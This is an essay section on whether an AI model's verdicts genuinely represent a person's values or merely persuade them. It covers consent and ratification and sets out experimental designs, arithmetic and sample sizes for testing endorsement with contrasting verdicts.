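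Ronald Dworkin explained in the 1970s why a prediction can't take the place of consent. He was criticising Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, even a weak one. He gave the example of a painting he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before he learned how valuable it was. That wouldn't make it fair to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The fact that Mara would have agreed to a verdict may point to a good reason for it, but that reason has to justify the verdict, because she hasn't agreed to anything.

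Mara's endorsement is an actual "yes", so Dworkin's objection doesn't apply to it directly. The law also lets people approve afterwards of something an agent did for them without authority. This is called *ratification*, and it normally requires that they knew the important facts. If Mara learned exactly what the chatbot had told one driver, knew that her answer counted and approved, she would come close to ratifying that verdict. But her approval wouldn't cover the next thousand verdicts, and it would come after the driver had already been on the road for a week. Ticking "mostly represents me" in a survey falls well short of ratification.

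A company could still make the model Mara's representative without asking her, by treating its verdicts as hers. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes how people whom nobody elected can become representatives in this way. A person becomes a group's informal representative when an audience treats their statements as the group's, or relies on them to find out what its members want. Salkin stresses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this treatment is not authorisation. Revel and Pénigaud recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will run the country. They argue that AI systems should help people work out what they want, not make binding decisions.

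*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a model cast real votes for investors. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf at company meetings. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy in a trial, only 2% of those eligible took part. An AI representative could learn an investor's preferences and vote on every proposal, perhaps as the investor would if they had more time to study it.

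The proposal recognises that investors must be able to authorise their representatives and hold them accountable, but its measures are mostly about accountability. The representative would report each vote with its reasons, and the investor could correct the representative. The researchers also want its explanations to avoid undue persuasion, and suggest showing investors how they might vote if better informed, so that they can confirm or reject that vote. A model might well predict the votes of the 98% who never signed up, and might persuade most of them if they read its reasons. They would still have to authorise it by deciding beforehand which votes it may cast for them and how they can take that power back.

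## How can a study tell representation from persuasion?

To learn how often people endorse verdicts that don't fit them, a researcher has to show them some, and hardly anyone has. Fell ran both tests on the same 12 people but showed them only answers from their own representatives. A better study would include *contrasting verdicts*, meaning verdicts the model did not reach for the person reading them. If people accept those almost as often as the verdicts it did reach for them, their endorsement is weak evidence that the model represents them.

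### Building the study

Suppose several hundred people have written about what matters to them in medical privacy, and a model has judged the driver's case on behalf of each. To keep things simple, the only question is whether the chatbot should alert the licensing agency if the man refuses to stop driving. The researcher assigns people to five groups at random:

| Group | Rates the case first? | Then reads |
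|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Yes | A verdict |
| One-sided | Yes | A verdict and reasons for it |
| Two-sided | Yes | A verdict and reasons for and against it |
| Re-rating only | Yes | Something unrelated |
| No first rating | No | A verdict and reasons for it |

Whenever someone is assigned to read a verdict, a coin toss decides whether they see the model's verdict or the opposite one. They then say whether they endorse it. Everyone, whether or not they read a verdict, then rates the case and rates it again a month later.

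The first rating shows whether a person already agreed with the verdict. If Mara chose the alert and then endorses "alert no one", the researcher can't attribute her endorsement to a view she had already stated. The researcher can also ask how sure she is and what decided it. Similarly, Wu suggests having people who compare chatbot responses state their criteria before they commit to a choice.

The coin toss shows whether people would have endorsed the opposite verdict too. It also makes the comparison between people fairer. Suppose the model says "alert no one" to everybody. Without the coin toss, only people who put privacy first would read a verdict that matched their rating, and they might be more or less agreeable than others. The coin toss gives half of them a matching verdict and half the opposite one, and does the same for people who would alert the agency.

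Comparing the verdict-only group with the one-sided group shows what the rationale adds, provided the rationales for the two verdicts are equally good. A weak rationale for the opposite verdict would make the model seem to understand the person better than it does. The same model should write both rationales, at the same length and with as many references to the person's own words. If the system normally picks the best of 16 drafts, it should do so for both verdicts. Outsiders can then rate the rationales to check that they are equally convincing. Palta and colleagues ran a small check of this kind before their main study, but their aim was to find the model that wrote the most convincing rationales. Four people compared rationales by four models, and GPT-4o's got the most votes.

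People in the two-sided group can be given exactly the same reasons whichever verdict they are shown. If they still lean towards that verdict, the reasons can't explain it, and the likely cause is anchoring or deference to the model.

The re-rating group measures how often people change their answers when nobody has tried to influence them. *Self-delivered misinformation*, a choice-blindness experiment, shows why this matters. When people had accepted a reversed answer as their own, they later gave a different answer from their original one 70% of the time. They also did so for 19% of the answers that nobody had altered.

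The rating a month later shows whether a change lasts. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about their own survey answers made people see themselves as more open to the other side's candidate, "at least momentarily". Evidence on whether such changes affect anything else is mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers on political issues during a Swedish election. People noticed at most 22% of the reversals, and some changed how they intended to vote. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tried this in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were also less confident in the reversed answers, even when they hadn't noticed the reversal. So it is worth asking Mara how confident she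 is both before and after she endorses a verdict, because a drop could reveal doubts she didn't express when she said "yes".

### Does rating first make people stubborn?

Mara has already chosen the alert, so she may reject "alert no one" just to be consistent. The study would then underestimate how much the rationale persuades people who have never rated the case, and most of the people a real system would serve are in that group.

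Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, measured this kind of distortion. They ran six well-known political experiments on 13,163 American adults and varied at random whether people also answered the main question beforehand. Answering first shrank the effects by about 20% on average. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, an earlier and much smaller comparison, had found little or no such bias. Putting more questions between the two answers didn't reduce the distortion.

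Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most studies, because it roughly halved the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty. They also found that half the people whose answers had changed said their views hadn't, which is another reason not to rely on asking Mara afterwards.

Comparing people who rated first with those who didn't shows how much the distortion matters here. The researcher should compare the two groups' overall endorsement rates, and also check whether the gap in endorsement between the model's verdict and the opposite one is wider among people who rated first. The second check is needed because rating first could make people more likely to endorse verdicts that match their rating and less likely to endorse those that don't, and the two changes could cancel out in the overall rate.

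### The arithmetic for a yes-or-no verdict

Let *p* be the share of people whose own rating matches the model's verdict. Let *a* be the share of those people who endorse the verdict, and *b* the share who endorse it among everyone else. Then the share of all people who endorse the model's verdict is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

For the opposite verdict, the two kinds of people swap places. Those who disagreed with the model now read a verdict that matches their rating, and there are 1 − *p* of them. If *a* and *b* stay the same, the share who endorse the opposite verdict is

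(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*.

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the difference in endorsement between the two verdicts:

(2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*).

The first factor measures how well the model predicts people's ratings, and is zero when it does no better than a coin toss. The second measures how well people distinguish verdicts they would have given from those they wouldn't.

In an invented case, the model matches 60% of people's ratings. The rationale makes people who already agreed slightly more likely to endorse the verdict, and everyone else far more likely:

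| | Verdict only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse a verdict that matches their rating (*a*) | 90% | 95% |
| Endorse a verdict that doesn't (*b*) | 20% | 70% |
| Endorse the model's verdict | 62% | 85% |
| Endorse the opposite verdict | 48% | 80% |
| Difference | 14 points | 5 points |

The rationale raises the endorsement score from 62% to 85%, but 80% would have endorsed the opposite verdict. A company that ran only the endorsement test would count the higher score as an improvement. Without the rationale, 87% of the people who endorse the model's verdict had chosen it themselves. With the rationale, only 67% had, barely more than the 60% of the whole sample who had chosen it.

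Sim and colleagues' study of medical decisions had no contrasting verdicts, but the formula gives a rough estimate of how often participants would have endorsed them. In the study's results, *p* is 0.75, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.47. If those rates also held for the opposite verdicts, participants would have endorsed about 61% of them, which makes the reported 87% less impressive. The estimate is rough because *b* comes from just 19 choices.

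### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that people treat the two verdicts alike. Suppose instead that "alert the agency" sounds harsh, so everyone is 10 points less likely to endorse it, whatever they chose themselves. If the model gives everybody the verdict "alert no one", endorsement in the verdict-only group will be 24 points higher for its verdict than for the opposite one, instead of 14. Even if the model matched only half of people's ratings, its verdict would have a 10-point lead. The researcher can avoid this by calculating *a* and *b* separately for each verdict, or by choosing cases where the model gives each verdict to about half the people, so that the harsh verdict is the model's about as often as it is the contrasting one.

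The two verdicts could also differ because the model captured some people's views more accurately than their first ratings did, which would count in its favour. In that case, people who had chosen the alert would often switch to "alert no one" when the model had reached that verdict for them, while people who had agreed with the model would seldom switch to the opposite verdict. If both groups switched equally often, the rationales would simply be persuasive.

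*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) made a similar comparison using questions with correct answers. People abandoned their own answer for the AI's 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. So they recognised some better answers, but about a third of the time they would have followed the AI whether or not it was right. Mara's case has no correct answer to check against, so the nearest substitute is the rating a month later. If most people who switched to the model's verdict still hold it then, and most who switched to the opposite verdict have gone back, that would be fairly good evidence that the model had found something in their values that they had overlooked.

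Unstable ratings also distort the result. Suppose people give their usual answer 89% of the time, so they agree with themselves 80% of the time when they rate again. Some people whose rating didn't match the verdict will have a usual view that does. If people judge a verdict by their usual view, endorsing 90% of the verdicts that match it and 20% of those that don't, the measured *b* will be 32%, even though nobody was persuaded. The researcher can use the re-rating group to estimate the extra 12 points and subtract them.

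A rationale can also lower *a*. Palta and colleagues found that arguments for an obvious answer made people doubt it. The formula still works in such cases, but the endorsement rate might fall instead of rising.

### The opposite verdict, or one made for someone else?

A yes-or-no question has an obvious opposite verdict, but many questions have more than two answers. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), an AI agent gave people directions to a goal, and its wrong suggestions pointed the opposite way. This worked for left and right, but the third direction had no opposite. If Mara can also choose to leave the driving alone, none of her three responses is the opposite of the other two.

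A more serious weakness of the opposite verdict is that a model can beat it by giving everyone the popular answer. Suppose 90% of people would alert no one and the model says "alert no one" to all of them. Its verdict would beat the opposite one by 56 points in the verdict-only group, even if the model had read nothing people wrote.

Using a verdict made for another participant as the contrast would detect this model, because it gives everyone the same verdict. In general, if *q* is the share of people whose rating matches the contrasting verdict, the difference in endorsement is (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*). For the opposite verdict, *q* is 1 − *p*. If this model's verdicts are swapped between participants, *q* equals *p* and the difference is zero.

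For a yes-or-no question, another person's verdict is either the same as Mara's or the opposite. When it is the same, only the rationales differ, and Mara can compare them. Suppose the model says "alert no one" for both Mara and a stranger, citing distrust of chatbot companies for her and patients who stop mentioning their symptoms for him. If she thinks his rationale represents her as well as her own does, hers has captured nothing particular to her. This comparison would detect the Barnum effect that may have misled Fell's participants.

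Swapping in a stranger's verdict tests whether the model can distinguish between people. This is a demanding test because models tend to give different people similar answers, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found. If a model's verdicts match 60% of people's own ratings and its verdicts for strangers match 52%, the difference in endorsement is under 6 points without a rationale and 2 points with the persuasive one. A difference of zero would be hard to interpret by itself, since people might accept any verdict, or they might be discerning but have read the same verdict either way. It is therefore best to also show people the opposite verdict, to test whether they will reject one.

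### Four answers to the same question

Yun and colleagues have come closest to this design so far. Each of the 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for several weeks considered five questions. Two were the same for everyone, one about the duties of the wealthy and the other about whether community matters more than individual freedom. Participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a potential friend.

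For each question, participants read four unlabelled answers and rated them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The model had written one answer from the participant's chats, one from their values questionnaire, one from randomly chosen values, and one as the participant's opposite.

| Basis for the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Their own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
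| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Values questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The person's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The answers based on chats averaged about 4.8 out of 6, but that score would be hard to interpret without the random answers for comparison. Those averaged about 3.6, which shows how high a model can score without representing anyone in particular. Some participants gave the random answers middling ratings because the answers seemed "nice", or general enough to suit any values. The gap of about 1.2 points is good evidence that the chats gave the model information about each person.

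The opposite answers didn't always conflict. One participant gave a 6 to both the answer based on his chats and its opposite, saying "they're not contradictory". A person can agree with two quite different answers to open questions like these, but this is much harder when the question is whether to alert an agency.

Participants also read all four answers together, which makes it easier to spot the odd one out than in an ordinary endorsement test, where people read only one. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflected both the view an answer expressed and how much it sounded like the person. Some opposites were written in a noticeably different style. For one participant, the chat-based answer about community was casual, while the opposite one included the phrase "I would posit". Participants could therefore give an answer a low rating because they disagreed with it or because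 they don't talk that way. They had answered their own three questions in an earlier survey, so a researcher could also run a prediction test using those answers as independent ratings.

### How many people would it take?

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two endorsement rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

7.85 × [*r*(1 − *r*) + *s*(1 − *s*)] / (*r* − *s*)²

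people, where *r* and *s* are the two rates. The invented case would need these numbers:

| Comparison | People needed |
|---|---|
| Model's verdict or the opposite, verdict only (62% and 48%) | 195 in each of 2 groups |
| Model's verdict or the opposite, with a rationale (85% and 80%) | 903 in each of 2 groups |
| Whether the rationale shrinks the difference from 14 points to 5 | 749 in each of 4 groups |
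| Matching or non-matching verdict, with a rationale (95% and 70%) | 33 in each of 2 groups |

In the last row, a researcher who has the first ratings needs fewer than 70 people to find out whether readers of the rationale can still distinguish the verdicts at all, compared with about 1,800 without those ratings. The model is right only 60% of the time, so the difference between its verdict and the opposite one is small. The first ratings let the researcher avoid the model's errors by comparing *a* with *b* directly.

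Those numbers are small because the invented effects are large. If a rationale raised *b* only from 20% to 30%, the researcher would need about 290 people with a non-matching verdict in each group. A sensible researcher would also plan for smaller effects among people who rate first. If the 14-point difference shrank by a fifth, each group would need about 300 people instead of 195. The stranger's verdict would require even more people. With the figures above, each group would need about 1,200 without a rationale and 5,300 with one.

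Having each person judge many cases would reduce these numbers, though ten answers from one person give less information than one answer each from ten people. Showing everyone both verdicts in random order would also reduce them, but the first verdict can affect how people judge the second. Mara, for example, would find it hard to endorse "alert no one" and then "alert the agency" without feeling inconsistent.

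Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that the combined estimate is still correct if reading one verdict lowers endorsement of the next by the same amount in either order. If the amounts differ, the estimate is off by half the gap between them. Suppose reading the model's verdict first lowers endorsement of the opposite verdict by 10 points, but reading the opposite verdict first lowers endorsement of the model's by only 2. The gap is 8 points, so the estimate is off by 4, and a true difference of 14 points would come out as 18.

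Researchers often run a statistical test for such carryover and combine the data if they find none. Liu and Zhang advise against this because the test is usually less likely to detect carryover than the experiment is to detect its main effect. But people's answers to the first verdict they read form a valid experiment by themselves, so a researcher can add a second verdict and still report the first answers separately.

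### Making "no" as easy as "yes"

Some people will say yes to almost any question about whether something represents them. Suppose a fifth of those who would otherwise reject a verdict accept it out of politeness or haste. In the verdict-only group, endorsement of the model's verdict then rises from 62% to about 70%, and the difference in endorsement between the two verdicts falls from 14 points to 11. The coin toss removes the part of this effect that raises endorsement of both verdicts equally, but it can't restore the original difference.

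A better question would be "What should the chatbot do on your behalf?", with both answers listed in random order and a note showing which one the verdict recommends. Mara then has to pick an answer whether or not she agrees with the verdict. She should also be able to say she has no view, since Ghafouri and colleagues point out that answers shift dramatically when surveys let people say they don't know. Rejecting the verdict should take no more work than accepting it. If only people who reject it have to write an explanation, some will accept it to avoid writing one.

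Mara may also say no for different reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who read an AI's verdict on a factual claim could either use it or do more research. Those who chose more research then said whether they thought the AI was wrong or they needed more information themselves. An endorsement test could likewise let Mara choose between "this is wrong about me" and "I can't tell yet". Researchers should ask her separately whether she could accept the verdict as a company's policy, so that she doesn't have to use the question about her own view to say so.

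### Is it fair to show people the wrong verdict?

If the coin toss gives Mara the opposite verdict, telling her that a model wrote it on her behalf would be a lie. The researcher can avoid lying by telling everyone at the start that the model wrote only some of the verdicts for the person reading them. The study that gave people wrong directions similarly warned participants beforehand that wrong suggestions would point the opposite way. A warning probably makes people more critical than they would be with a real product, so the endorsement rates may be too low. But it applies to both verdicts, so comparing their endorsement rates is still fair.

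The rationales should also be honest, including the one for the contrasting verdict, even if a made-up statistic would make it more convincing. Anthis and colleagues changed their AI agents' instructions before letting them talk to human participants, telling them to stay honest and not deceive anyone.

How much harm a contrasting verdict could do depends on the subject. A good argument about a driver they will never meet will harm few readers, but a persuasive case against resuscitation could harm someone who is seriously ill and may soon have to decide. For such subjects, researchers could use an invented patient or leave out the rationale. Even mild material can bother people. One of Yun and colleagues' participants agreed that an answer was the opposite of him, then wondered whether that made him seem dumb.

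Afterwards, people should learn which verdict they read and see their first rating again, along with the reasons on the other side. Yun and colleagues revealed where each answer came from as soon as participants had rated all four. Explaining immediately is harder here because it would affect the rating a month later, but waiting would leave people with a one-sided argument for that month. For a subject like resuscitation, the explanation should come immediately, and the later rating would then measure only the effect that remains after it. If the study uses real AI representatives, it must also keep people's endorsements of contrasting verdicts out of the data their representatives learn from. Otherwise Mara's representative could start defending a view she took from a randomly assigned verdict.

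### Letting participants vote on the slate

Fish and colleagues suggest that when the stakes are high, participants should vote on the model's slate alongside statements that participants wrote. A real decision process could use this check without deceiving anyone or assigning verdicts at random.

With 100 participants and five statements, as in the abortion study, the organisers would check the guarantee against the participants' own statements. The slate fails if at least 20 people rate the same participant's statement at or above some level, such as "excellently", and rate their matched statements below that level. The organisers could then run the process again, or choose a slate that passes the same check against all the statements people voted on. Fish and colleagues point out that the result is then no worse than an ordinary vote on participants' statements, even if the model made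 serious mistakes or someone manipulated it.

The participants' statements work like contrasting verdicts here. People can reject the model's text in favour of a specific alternative that the model had no part in writing. Real ratings also replace GPT-4o's predictions.

The alternatives are at a disadvantage, though, because participants wrote only three sentences each, while GPT-4o could choose among many drafts. A participant's statement could fit 20 people better and still lose because it is clumsily written. The organisers could have a model tidy up each statement and ask its author to approve the result, but authors might accept changes they hadn't intended. Having all 100 people rate all 105 statements would also require 10,500 ratings.

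The vote protects only groups large enough to deserve their own statement. If Mara and 18 others rated her statement "exceptionally" and thought the slate represented them poorly, the organisers would still adopt the slate.
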